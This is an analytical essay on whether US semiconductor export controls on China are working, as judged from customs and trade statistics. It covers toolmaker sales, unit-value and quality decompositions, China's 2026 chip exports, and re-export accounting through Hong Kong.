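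The effects of the controls are even harder to see in a boom. Chip sales in China were 124.9 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to industry figures in the Chinese news report *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (凤凰网, 2026). Demand for AI hardware and a shortage of memory chips had raised sales worldwide, so the increase does not show that the controls had weakened.

McKinsey's *Exploring export controls* (2025) concludes that the 2022 controls had no noticeable effect on market trends after two years, and attributes this to the narrowness of the rules. Its chart combines American exports to China of chips, chip materials and chipmaking equipment, which totaled about $7 billion in 2014, $11 billion in 2018, more than $20 billion in 2021, and about $16 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Measured from 2021, exports fell by at least a fifth, but the fall began before most of the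 controls, and exports might have grown without them. Bonnet and colleagues, however, compare controlled trade with similar uncontrolled trade and estimate that the controls reduced American chip exports to China.

McKinsey's total also leaves out accelerators shipped directly from Taiwan, so it would have been about the same whether China received a million H100s a year or none.

American toolmakers have also increasingly shipped to China from abroad. CSIS compared the Chinese equipment sales of the three largest, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, with American exports of chipmaking machinery to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The 2024 ratio means that about two thirds of the companies' Chinese sales came from factories outside the United States, such as those in Singapore and Malaysia. At these ratios, their sales to China would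 have nearly doubled from 2021 to 2024 even if American equipment exports had stayed flat. People in the industry told CSIS that companies first shipped from abroad to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. In 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California, and mentioned that the company also had plants in Israel and Singapore.

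### The surge in equipment purchases

China's chip imports fell in 2023 while its imports of chipmaking equipment rose. Bonnet and colleagues report that equipment imports in December 2023 were almost double those of a year earlier. Growth in equipment imports stayed strong through the first half of 2024 and then eased. Suppliers in the European Union, Japan and Singapore gained most, while shipments from the United States dipped after October 2022 and recovered only modestly.

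Toolmakers' accounts show the same surge without relying on customs codes. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (House Select Committee on the CCP, October 2025) uses sales data that congressional investigators collected from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which together have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. The five companies' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. China's share was 44 percent at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The figures include servicing as well as machines and follow each company's financial year, so they do not match customs totals exactly.

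Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment rose by two thirds in the two years after Washington restricted them. Whether this means the controls failed depends on what the machines were for and why buyers wanted them at the time.

CSIS argues that the controls changed the kind of equipment China bought without much changing the total. It says that Chinese chipmakers, unable to buy the most advanced tools, invested in mature-node production, which the October 2022 rule deliberately did not restrict. The advanced tools they would have bought went to factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. ASML's chief financial officer described demand similarly in July 2024, when he told analysts that the company bases its forecasts on the world's need for wafers, not on any one country's purchases. If CSIS is right, the surge is compatible with the controls working as intended.

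CSIS also thinks that much of the buying was stockpiling. Washington had said since 2022 that it would update the rules every year, which gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still working through earlier purchases. The next month, a Lam executive said that customers were building up inventory. CSIS concludes that many of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

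Some of the toolmakers told the House committee that their customers outside China cut spending in 2023, so they used the spare capacity to fill Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Part of the 2023 surge would then reflect decisions that Chinese companies made before the October 2022 rule. The toolmakers have an interest in this explanation because it makes their sales look routine, but it fits the weak chip market in 2023.

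The House committee, which wants much tighter controls, has the most alarming explanation. It argues that the sales helped SMIC and a network of factories working for Huawei build capacity and technical skill, including the ability to make advanced chips. The committee does not deny that most of the new capacity is for older chips, but it complains that the rules cannot confine the equipment to that part of the industry.

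### What happened after 2024

If buyers were mainly stockpiling, purchases should have slumped once they had enough. The figures below, from the Japanese toolmakers' association SEAJ (2026), are toolmakers' billings to customers in each place.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $49.6 billion | $49.3 billion | 0% |
| Taiwan | $16.6 billion | $31.5 billion | +90% |
| South Korea | $20.5 billion | $25.8 billion | +26% |
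| North America | $13.7 billion | $10.9 billion | −20% |
| World | $117.1 billion | $135.1 billion | +15% |

Chinese purchases did not slump, and the industry association SEMI reported a marked rise in shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025. This is evidence against the surge being a single burst of early buying, but companies that expect new restrictions every year might keep buying early for several years.

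Individual toolmakers' figures are more consistent with a stockpile running down. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, close to what its chief executive had forecast for the year. Chinese chipmakers may have bought ahead most heavily in lithography, where they had the fewest alternatives and the most reason to expect new limits. If so, purchases of other equipment would have made up the difference in the national total.

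Someone could also use the same table to argue that the controls work. Equipment purchases outside China rose by 27 percent in 2025, so China's share of the world total fell from 42 to 37 percent. SEMI attributes that year's growth largely to the most advanced logic and memory chips and to packaging for AI, and the controls bar China from buying much of that equipment. But China had just finished two years of heavy buying, and its purchases might have levelled off anyway. World purchases reached a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). 张 (2026), in the Chinese financial news report *半导体设备企业三季报*, describes the Chinese market as having reached a high plateau after its expansion.

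Equipment imports are becoming harder to interpret because Chinese factories are buying a larger share of their tools from domestic makers. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean news report, puts Chinese-made tools at about 23 percent of the country's equipment purchases by value and 35 percent of the machines installed. CSIS's estimate for 2023 was only 9.6 percent by value, although it noted that others in the industry put the figure at 15 percent. If a country's total purchases stay level while the domestic share rises from 10 to 23 percent, its imports fall by about 14 percent even though its factories add as much capacity as before.

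CSIS warns against concluding from a fall in imports of this kind that the controls succeeded, or that they backfired by creating Chinese competitors. China's 2015 industrial roadmap already set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including 30 percent of equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre production by 2025. Research spending by China's largest listed toolmakers grew very fast before 2022 and somewhat more slowly afterwards. CSIS suggests that the controls may have slowed the toolmakers by cutting off foreign parts and expertise, or that their customers were stockpiling foreign machines. It also points to solar panels, where China came to dominate production of both the panels and the equipment used to make them without any American controls.

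이 reports that in 2026 a worldwide shortage of equipment, as well as the controls, was pushing Chinese chipmakers towards domestic suppliers. China's equipment imports could therefore fall because foreign toolmakers were busy with AI orders from Taiwan and Korea.

### What the machines were for

Evidence about factories mostly supports the mature-node explanation. The House committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since Washington restricted SMIC in 2020 and China as a whole in 2022, while its share of world production of older chips had risen. In February 2023, just before national equipment imports rose sharply, SMIC said that difficulty getting equipment was delaying a new factory, according to Gordon. The controls could therefore have hurt SMIC, one of their main targets, even as the national total rose.

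Production data also suggest that Chinese companies used many of the new machines. Bonnet and colleagues, drawing on figures from the research firm TechInsights, found that China's share of world chip output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, and they think new factories are a plausible reason. Some of the increase may have come from other countries cutting output in a weak market, which would raise China's share even if its factories made no more chips.

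This account applies less well to memory factories. The House committee notes that manufacturers upgrade memory plants continually, so the American thresholds for "advanced" memory cover most of what China makes. Equipment for Yangtze Memory, the country's largest maker of flash storage, or Changxin, its largest DRAM maker, may therefore have gone to production that the United States considers advanced, even while advanced logic production barely grew.

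The types of machine that China bought are more revealing than the amount it spent. ASML makes about 83 percent of the world's lithography machines. The House committee worked out how many of the machines it sold went to China:

| ASML lithography machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (older type) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All types | 29% | 44% | 59% |

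By 2024 China was buying 59 percent of the machines but providing only 36 percent of ASML's revenue. The gap reflects the extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost far more and which ASML is not allowed to sell to China. China's share of the dry machines, which are of little use for the newest chips, also rose sharply, as one would expect if it was building mature-node factories. But China's shares rose partly because customers elsewhere were buying less.

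Orders for immersion machines are harder to interpret. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best models, and Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, then dropped to zero. Orders for a less advanced model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The controls clearly changed what China bought, but the NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre chips as well as mature 28-nanometre ones.

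### The same machine in two kinds of factory

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Immersion machines put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines, but there is still a limit to how close together they can print lines in one exposure. At 28 nanometres, one exposure is enough for most of a chip's layers. To make a 7-nanometre chip with the same machine, engineers split the pattern of a dense layer across several masks and print them one after another, with etching and other steps in between. The lines from later exposures fall in the gaps between the earlier ones.

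Each extra exposure takes up machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a day, and any small misalignment between exposures can ruin chips. The House committee notes that Chinese 7-nanometre production on these machines appears to be much less efficient as a result. A company that has government support and cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines may well accept this inefficiency.

Many other tools are even less specific to a node. Every chip factory needs machines to deposit and etch thin films, clean wafers and check for defects, and many models work for both old and new processes. The industry calls this equipment node-agnostic. Washington bans exports of more than three dozen types of equipment to all of China because only advanced factories need them. It generally restricts node-agnostic tools only when they are going to an advanced factory or a company on the Entity List, because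 a complete ban would also stop production of ordinary chips.

Even if every model had its own customs code, the data would show only how many NXT:1980i machines arrived each month, not how many were used to make 7-nanometre chips. A buyer could also install a machine on a 28-nanometre line and later move it or convert the line. The House committee suspects that buyers do this, though its investigation did not look for illegal diversion.

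The buyers' legal status also changes. The committee calculated that 45 percent of the China revenue of four of the five toolmakers in 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were on American restriction lists by February 2025. These lists cover investment and military ties as well as exports, so not all of the sales needed a licence. In many cases Washington listed the buyer only after the sale. Sales to companies already on a list fell from 29 percent of Lam's China revenue in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024, while the share from all companies listed by early 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent. Lam may have replaced listed customers with others that Washington had not yet listed. The drop would have looked like a success in 2024, but the later lists suggest a workaround.

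The committee's sales figures for listed buyers measure what the controls were meant to change more closely than any national total does. In 2024 the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a list, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The committee reports that the American sales had fallen by 56 percent since 2022 and that the other two companies' sales had more than tripled. But a footnote in its report describes sales under the same definition as roughly steady, which seems to contradict the American figure, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even a 56 percent fall would be about $1 billion, while the five companies' total sales to China grew by about $15 billion over the same period.

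## Average prices: dearer chips or better chips?

The unit value, the average price of everything under a customs code, is an unreliable measure of how good the chips are. It may rise because better chips are getting through the controls, or fall because the controls are forcing China to buy weaker ones, but it can also fall because the same chips have become cheaper. In 2024 China's chip imports grew faster by count than by value and the average price fell by about 4 percent, to about 70 cents, but that fall alone does not show that the controls were working.

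### Splitting a change in the average price

Suppose a product code covers only memory chips at $3 each and accelerators at $10,000 each. In the first year a country imports a million memory chips and 100 accelerators. The table shows two things that might happen the next year.

| | Memory chips | Accelerators | Total value | Unit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 at $3 | 100 at $10,000 | $4.0 million | $4 |
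| Second year, case A | 1,000,000 at $6 | none | $6.0 million | $6 |
| Second year, case B | 1,000,000 at $3 | 300 at $10,000 | $6.0 million | $6 |

In both cases the value of imports rises by half and the number of pieces barely changes. But in case A the country has lost all its accelerators, and in case B it has three times as many as before.

Economists have a standard way of separating the two effects. Aw and Roberts (1986), in *Measuring quality change in quota-constrained import markets*, applied it to American shoe imports, and Boorstein and Feenstra (1987), in *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74*, worked out the theory behind it. The basic equation is

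change in ln(unit value) = change in ln(price index) + change in product mix

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the two parts add up exactly. For small changes it is close to the percentage change. The price index follows the price of each good separately and averages the changes, weighting each good by its mean share of spending in the two years. It does not move when buyers merely switch from one good to another. Subtracting it from the change in the unit value leaves the change in product mix.

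A rise from $4 to $6 is a change of 0.405 in logarithms. In case B no price changed, so the whole 0.405 comes from product mix. In case A the mix got much worse. The loss of the accelerators would by itself have lowered the unit value from $4 to $3, a change of −0.288, but the doubling of memory prices then raised it from $3 to $6, a change of +0.693.

The price index for case A excludes accelerators because nobody bought any in the second year. Including them at their old price would give about 0.61 for price and −0.20 for mix. The split therefore depends partly on how the analyst treats goods that disappear, which is a problem when studying a ban, since a ban can remove goods from trade entirely.

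Customs data allow a partial version of this calculation. Memory chips and processors have separate six-digit codes, so an analyst can treat each code as one good and its unit value as that good's price. This would be enough to tell case A from case B. But accelerators share the processor code with phone and laptop processors, so a change in the mix of chips can still change that code's unit value. Suppose Chinese buyers replaced H100s with cheaper H20s. The unit value of the processor code would fall, and the index would count this as a fall in prices even if neither chip had become cheaper. Boorstein and Feenstra had the same problem with steel, even with 116 product categories. Hayakawa's estimates of how the chip controls affected prices also use customs codes, so a change of mix within a code can affect them too.

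Boorstein and Feenstra call the product mix term "quality". That makes sense for steel, where they assume that buyers choose among varieties by relative price. But memory chips and accelerators do different jobs, often in the same server, so a country that imports more of one and less of the other has not bought a better version of the same product.

### How import quotas raised quality

The economists who developed these methods were mostly studying quotas, which limit the amount of a good that a country may import. In 1968 the United States persuaded Japan and the European Community to limit the tonnage, but not the value, of the steel they sold it. In 1981 Japan agreed to a similar limit on the number of cars it exported there.

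Limits of this kind favour expensive varieties. Scarcity lets sellers charge more, and they tend to add about the same number of dollars to every unit, because otherwise they would use more of their allowance for whichever variety earned the larger markup. An extra $1,000 raises the price of a $4,000 car by 25 percent but the price of an $8,000 car by only 12.5 percent, so the expensive car becomes relatively cheaper and buyers move towards it. A percentage tariff doesn't cause this shift because it raises both prices in proportion.

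Steel imports fell from 15.7 million tons in 1968 to 11.7 million in 1969, the first year of the limit, while the unit value rose by about 15 percent. Boorstein and Feenstra attribute about half of that rise to a shift towards more expensive products. The shift did not continue at that pace. From 1969 to 1973 the yearly rises in the unit value added up to 53 percent, and the change in product mix accounted for only 7.4 of those points.

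Steel imports in 1971 show how misleading a unit value can be. President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on imports, and the Japanese and Europeans, who considered this a breach of their quota agreement, shipped more steel than their quotas allowed. Much of the extra steel was of cheaper kinds, so the unit value fell by 2.4 percent even though the price index rose by 2.3 percent.

Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, used a different method for cars. The average price of Japanese cars imported into the United States rose by 17.4 percent in the first year of the export limit, compared with about 6 percent a year before. To find out how much of the increase came from better quality, Feenstra ran a hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic of a product, such as a car's length, weight or horsepower. The price that the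 regression predicts from a model's characteristics serves as a measure of that model's quality.

From 1980 to 1981, the prices of Japanese models rose by about 20 percent and their quality by 6 percent. Prices of small American cars, which were not subject to the limit, rose by 11 percent and their quality by less than 1 percent. From this comparison, Feenstra concluded that about two thirds of the price rise caused by the limit reflected better cars and one third was a true price increase. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) also supports the theory about tariffs. It found substantial upgrading in Japanese cars but no clear change in Japanese compact trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff instead of a quota.

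Aw and Roberts found that upgrading accounted for 12 percent of the rise in the average import price of shoes when the United States limited shoe imports from Korea and Taiwan from 1977 to 1981. This is much less than for cars, but the figures are not comparable. Feenstra first removed the price increases that would have happened anyway, using the small American cars as a guide, while the shoe and steel figures are shares of the whole rise, including the part due to the decade's high inflation.

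The effect also seems to work in reverse. When quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing ended in January 2005, US prices of the Chinese goods that had been restricted fell by 38 percent that year, while prices of unrestricted Chinese goods changed little. *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (Harrigan and Barrows, 2006) found that the quality of the previously restricted goods also fell substantially.

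### Why a performance cap should push the other way

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 limit how powerful each chip may be, but sellers may send as many chips below the limit as they like. Unlike a quota on the number of chips, which encourages sellers to make each one as valuable as possible, a performance cap removes the most valuable chips. The mix of chips sold should therefore get worse, with sellers designing chips just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20.

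A cap can also increase the number of chips a country imports. An H100 has about 6.6 times the TPP of an H20, so a buyer who wanted the TPP of 100 H100s would need about 660 H20s. If an H20 cost half as much as an H100, customs tables would show 6.6 times as many pieces, 3.3 times the value and half the unit value. Readers could conclude from the higher value that the controls had failed, or from the lower unit value that they had worked. The buyer would have the same TPP as before at more than three times the cost.

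Buyers who cannot get the best chips compete for the ones they are allowed to buy, which pushes up the price of those chips. A cap should raise the price index while shifting the product mix toward less advanced chips, so the unit value could rise, fall or stay the same. A flat unit value after October 2022 is therefore not evidence that the controls had no effect.

The only historical case close to a cap is the 1972 renewal of the steel agreement, which put tighter limits on expensive kinds such as stainless steel. Upgrading was small afterwards, at 1 to 2 percent a year. But this is weak evidence, because a surge in world demand soon made the agreement irrelevant. Boorstein and Feenstra note that it restricted the Europeans only in 1973 and the Japanese in neither 1973 nor 1974.

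The January 2026 policy on H200s mixes several of these instruments. It raises the cap, which should improve the mix of chips that reach China. It also limits shipments of each product to half the number the seller ships to American customers, so a seller cannot use one chip's allowance to ship more of a better one. Boorstein found that such narrowly defined limits in later steel quotas reduced upgrading but did not stop it. The 25 percent tariff favours weaker chips such as the H20 because it covers only the most powerful permitted chips, whereas a tariff on every chip would be neutral.

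### Inferring quality from what buyers choose

A hedonic regression for AI chips would need each model's price, TPP and memory bandwidth, but customs tables include none of these. Trade economists therefore often infer quality from prices and quantities alone.

Khandelwal (2010), in *The Long and Short (of) Quality Ladders*, uses women's trousers to show why price alone does not measure quality. In 1999 the United States imported one type from Malaysia at an average price of $146 and from Portugal at $371, about two and a half times as much. But clothing workers earned nearly twice as much in Portugal, which would make its trousers more expensive whatever their quality, and Americans bought 82,000 dozen pairs from Malaysia and only 865 dozen from Portugal. Khandelwal therefore assumes that when two products have the same price, the one that sells more is better, because something other than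 price must be attracting buyers.

Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, turn this into a simple calculation:

ln(quantity) + σ × ln(price) = fixed effects + residual

ln(quality) = residual ÷ (σ − 1)

Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. With σ at 4, the value used for clothing, a 1 percent rise in one variety's price cuts its sales by about 4 percent. Adding σ × ln(price) to ln(quantity) corrects for this, so that high sales due only to a low price don't count as quality. The fixed effects remove factors common to all sales of a product, and those common to all sales to a country in a given year, such as a rise in its income. The residual is the unexplained demand. In the model, a 1 percent improvement in quality raises sales by σ − 1 percent, so dividing the residual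 by σ − 1 converts it into quality.

Suppose two sellers charge the same price and one sells eight times as much. The difference in their residuals is ln(8), or 2.08. Dividing by 3 gives 0.69, which is ln(2), so the estimated quality of the larger seller's product is twice that of the other's.

Khandelwal and colleagues applied the calculation to the end of the clothing quotas. Prices of the previously restricted goods fell by 0.206 in logarithms, or about 19 percent, relative to those of similar unrestricted goods. After adjustment for quality the fall was 0.166, which suggests that lower quality accounted for about a fifth of the price decline. However, most of their estimates of the decline in quality are statistically insignificant. Harrigan and Barrows found a substantial decline in quality from the same policy change. One reason for the difference may be that Harrigan and Barrows look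 for shifts between product categories, while Khandelwal and colleagues look for changes in what each firm sells within a category.

The method assumes that buyers get as many units as they want at the price they pay. This can hold under a quota, because the price rises until buyers want only as many units as the quota allows. But it fails when a government refuses licences and the seller does not raise its price.

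Take a chip that sells 8,000 units a year in China at $10,000, and suppose that a licence rule cuts this to 1,000. With σ still at 4, the estimated quality depends entirely on what happens to the price:

| Price after the rule | Estimated change in the chip's quality |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | −50% |
| $16,800 | none |
| $20,000 | +26% |

The chip is the same in all three rows. At $16,800 the method correctly shows no change in quality, because at that price buyers would want only 1,000 units. If the seller keeps the price at $10,000, the method treats the 7,000 lost sales as a loss of quality. If sellers exploit the shortage and charge $20,000 to buyers who will pay anything, the method wrongly shows an improvement.

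A complete ban causes a different error. The banned chip's sales fall to zero, which has no logarithm, so the chip drops out of the calculation. If buyers switch to permitted chips, the estimated quality of those chips rises. After the H100 disappeared from the Chinese market, a rise in H800 sales at an unchanged price would have counted as an improvement in the H800. If a rule cut the sales of every chip in a code by the same proportion, the fixed effect for China in that year would absorb the loss, which would then look like weak demand.

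An analyst could in principle correct the estimates by using the price Chinese buyers would have paid, such as the black market price. But customs forms record only the value importers declare, not what buyers who could not get the chips would have offered.

### The same wafer at two prices

Even identical chips can cost different amounts. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, used records of individual transactions with the physical details of each product, which customs statistics lack. They studied contract chipmaking, in which a company such as TSMC makes wafers to other companies' designs. For wafers with the same diameter, line width and other characteristics, Chinese factories charged 17 percent less than Taiwanese ones on average.

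A Chinese wafer might sell for less because it was worse in some way that the records did not show, or because the factory was new and needed to attract customers. Byrne and colleagues separate these explanations by tracking the price gap over time. The gap was widest when a manufacturing process was new and narrowed as the process aged. They argue that buyers need time to find and switch to a new supplier, so any gap that remains after several years must reflect quality. According to a summary of the research on the economics site VoxEU, 60 percent of the gap two and a half years after Chinese factories entered the market was unrelated to quality. If Chinese wafers were 17 percent cheaper at that point, about 10 points would be a real discount and 7 points would reflect lower quality.

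This also affects price indexes. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product from the same supplier, and leave out a new supplier when it first appears. When a customer moves from a Taiwanese factory to a cheaper Chinese one, the customer pays less but the index does not fall. In an earlier version of the study, *Price and Quality Dispersion in an Offshoring Market*, Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2012) report that Chinese factories gained 14.7 percentage points of market share, so many customers were making this move. As a result, the standard index fell almost 1 percentage point a year too slowly.

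Someone using unit values to study the trade would make the opposite mistake and read a fall in the average price as a fall in quality. Byrne and colleagues also criticise inferring quality from market share. The method underrates new suppliers, which sell little at first even when their products are as good and as cheap as anyone else's. The researchers confirmed this in their wafer data. An export ban is a much stronger obstacle to buying than unfamiliarity with a new supplier, so the error it causes should be larger.

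Their own method would not be much use for judging the chip controls. It cannot give an answer until years later, when prices have settled, and by then an AI accelerator is usually obsolete. The wafers in their sample also had line widths of 45 nanometres or more, well behind the advanced nodes that the controls target.

### China's chip exports in 2026

China exported $177.28 billion worth of chips in the first half of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 1H26 IC exports jump 96% on AI hardware demand* (2026). Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) puts October chip exports at $39.59 billion, 137.1 percent more than a year earlier. Readers could easily conclude from such large figures that China's chip industry has overcome the controls.

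Some commentators in Chinese media credit better chips. *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (Ma, 2026) quotes technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who acknowledges that AI demand has made memory scarce but considers the progress of China's own chip industry more important. *China's 20 Percent Foreign Trade Surge Built on Value* (Muhammad, 2026) cites the doubling of chip exports as evidence that China's "product mix has climbed". By contrast, *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes most of the increase to the price of memory.

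The number of chips exported supports the second explanation. Tom's Hardware reports that chip exports in January and February were worth 72.6 percent more than a year earlier, while the number of chips rose only 13.7 percent. The average price therefore rose about 52 percent (1.726 / 1.137). On a logarithmic scale, higher volume accounts for less than a quarter of the growth in value, and the higher average price accounts for the rest.

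That leaves the question of whether the same chips cost more or China was selling better ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest memory makers, have moved production to high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators, which has made ordinary memory scarce and expensive since late 2025. China's memory makers, Changxin and Yangtze Memory, sell mainly ordinary memory, so the shortage raises the price of what they already make. The timing fits this explanation, because growth in China's chip exports rose from 24.7 percent in the first ten months of 2025 to between 70 and 100 percent in 2026, after the shortage began.

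The technology explanation fits less well. Ma argues that more advanced manufacturing has cut Chinese producers' costs. Lower costs would normally lead to more sales at lower prices, but the number of chips rose modestly while the average price rose by half. Better products could also raise the average price, but it seems unlikely that a whole industry's products would improve that much within a year, just as memory prices were soaring.

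Neither side offers the full calculation, which would need a price index for China's chip exports, but a rough check is possible. If memory made up half the value of those exports at the start of 2025, its price would have had to roughly double by early 2026 to explain the whole 52 percent rise. If memory made up a quarter, its price would have had to triple. Anyone with data on memory contracts and the export value of memory chips could work out how much of the rise is left for product mix to explain.

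China exported 179.44 billion chips in the first half of the year at an average price of about 99 cents, so most must have been cheap. But there could still be a substantial trade in expensive chips, because adding a million $10,000 accelerators would raise the average by less than 6 cents.

The monthly value of chip exports was roughly flat from August to November, although annual growth rates make the boom look as if it was still accelerating. Exports were worth $40.73 billion in August, more than in October. November exports were 122 percent higher than a year earlier, but only 3.5 percent higher than in October, according to 财联社's *11月中国出口高增延续，集成电路同比倍增，成品油涨近九成* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That puts them at about $41 billion. Annual growth was high because exports had been low in the autumn of 2025. Caixin's *11月出口同比高增30.2% 集成电路出口额高位回落* (2026) describes rising prices as the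 main driver of AI-related exports and their volume as weak.

Some of the export value is not Chinese, because the exports include foreign chips that Chinese plants only package and test. Higher memory prices raise both the import and export values of this trade.

Muhammad reports that China's chip imports rose by 58 percent in the first ten months of 2026, to 3.88 trillion yuan, while exports rose by 101.9 percent, to 2.33 trillion. The increase in imports does not show that the controls are failing, because expensive memory also inflates the import figures. China is still not close to supplying itself. Its chip exports doubled, but the gap between imports and exports grew from about 1.3 trillion yuan to 1.55 trillion because imports started from a much higher level.

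### The American chips that China buys

The average price of the chips that China imports from the United States has risen much more than the average price of the chips it exports. CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal*, a note by an economic data company, puts the import price at less than $1 in 2017 and 2018 and nearly $4 in early 2025. CEIC interprets this as a move towards expensive chips such as AI accelerators and advanced processors. A few such chips can raise the average a lot. If the other chips cost $1 each, 300 accelerators at $10,000 each in every million chips would raise it to $4.

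AI chips are probably not the main reason, because China's customs service normally counts Nvidia's accelerators as imports from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. A more likely explanation is processors made in American factories, which are the largest part of America's chip exports to China in Hayakawa's data.

The average could also rise because China imports fewer cheap chips, even if its purchases of expensive ones stay the same. Suppose that Chinese buyers import 10 million American chips at 50 cents and 10,000 processors at $400, for an average of 90 cents. If they replace most of the cheap chips with Chinese or other non-American ones, so that they import only 1.15 million, and still buy 10,000 processors, the average rises to $3.94. The value of American sales falls by about half. In the decomposition, the whole price rise appears as a change in product mix and a move towards "quality",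 although no buyer has a better chip than before.

CEIC's figures are consistent with something like this up to 2023. The American share of China's chip imports by value fell from between 10 and 12 percent in 2017 to about 4 percent in 2023, as it might if China had stopped buying cheap American chips. But the share recovered to about 10 percent in early 2025, which a loss of cheap chip sales could not cause. Chinese buyers must have been spending more on American chips by then, relative to other chips, perhaps because they were buying early to avoid new tariffs or restrictions.

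China's own customs tables could help explain why the average price rose, because they separate processors, memory and other circuits by country of origin. If the unit value rose within the processor code, buyers were paying more for the same processors or choosing more expensive ones. If it rose only in the total, cheap chips had become a smaller share of imports.

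## Re-exports, and gaps between two countries' records

China's customs tables list a chip made in Taiwan as an import from Taiwan, even if a dealer in Hong Kong sold it. Hong Kong's tables list the same chip as a re-export to mainland China, meaning a good that was imported and then exported without substantial change. Taiwan's tables may list it as an export to Hong Kong. All three entries can be correct, so a mismatch between two countries' records often reflects only a difference in definitions. But a mismatch can also reveal trade that is missing from one country's records, and a recent analysis of such mismatches suggests that over $3 billion in restricted chips may have reached China through Malaysia.

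### Origin, consignment and destination

A good's country of origin is the country where it was made or, if several countries worked on it, generally the last to change it substantially. Its country of consignment is the country it was dispatched from, provided that nobody traded or reworked it on the way. Most countries, including China and the United States, record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination, the country where the exporter expects the good to end up. Hong Kong also publishes its imports by country of consignment.

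Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. If the manufacturer knows only about the dealer, Taiwan records an export to Singapore. Singapore records an import from Taiwan and a re-export to Malaysia, and Malaysia records an import from Taiwan. The server therefore appears in Malaysia's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, even though everyone filled in the forms correctly.

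Export records are only as accurate as the exporter's knowledge of where the goods are going. In 2025, Singapore's government said that servers that might contain Nvidia chips had come from the United States and gone on to Malaysia, but it did not know their final destination (Fortune, 2025). If the American sellers declared Singapore as the destination, American statistics will always show the servers as exports to Singapore.

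Every border crossing also adds to the trade totals. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends unpackaged chips to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells them to a packaging plant on the mainland. The plant sells the finished chips to another Hong Kong trader, who sells them to a phone factory in Shenzhen.

| Crossing | Value |
|---|---|
| Taiwan to Hong Kong | $100 |
| Hong Kong to the mainland | $102 |
| The mainland to Hong Kong | $130 |
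| Hong Kong to the mainland | $133 |

The four shipments add $465 to world chip exports and $235 to the mainland's chip imports, though the phone factory receives only $133 worth of chips. If the Taiwanese factory packaged the chips itself and shipped them straight to Shenzhen for $133, the mainland's chip imports would fall by 43 percent, and the phone factory would have as many chips as before.

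### Trade through Hong Kong

Many studies treat mainland China and Hong Kong as one destination to avoid some of these problems. The basic calculation from the exporter's side is

goods that stay in China = direct exports to the mainland + exports to Hong Kong − Hong Kong's re-exports to other places

Suppose American companies send $60 million of chips directly to the mainland and $40 million to Hong Kong. Hong Kong passes on $30 million to the mainland and $4 million to other countries, and keeps the rest. The formula gives 60 + 40 − 4, or $96 million.

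Chinese and Hong Kong records should give the same answer. The mainland records $90 million of imports from the United States, because it includes American chips that came through Hong Kong. Hong Kong records $40 million. The sum is $130 million, but this counts $30 million of chips twice and includes $4 million that went elsewhere. Subtracting those two amounts leaves $96 million again. In practice the two sides' figures don't match exactly, because import values include freight and insurance and Hong Kong's traders add a markup.

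Hayakawa sets out a similar identity but does not subtract re-exports to other countries on the importers' side. This makes little difference for American goods, because over 90 percent of Hong Kong's re-exports of them go to the mainland, and 2 to 3 percent go to Taiwan, the next largest destination. For this reason, and because the database had Hong Kong's re-exports only up to 2022, Hayakawa counts all exports to Hong Kong as exports to China. In the example above, this shortcut would give $100 million instead of $96 million.

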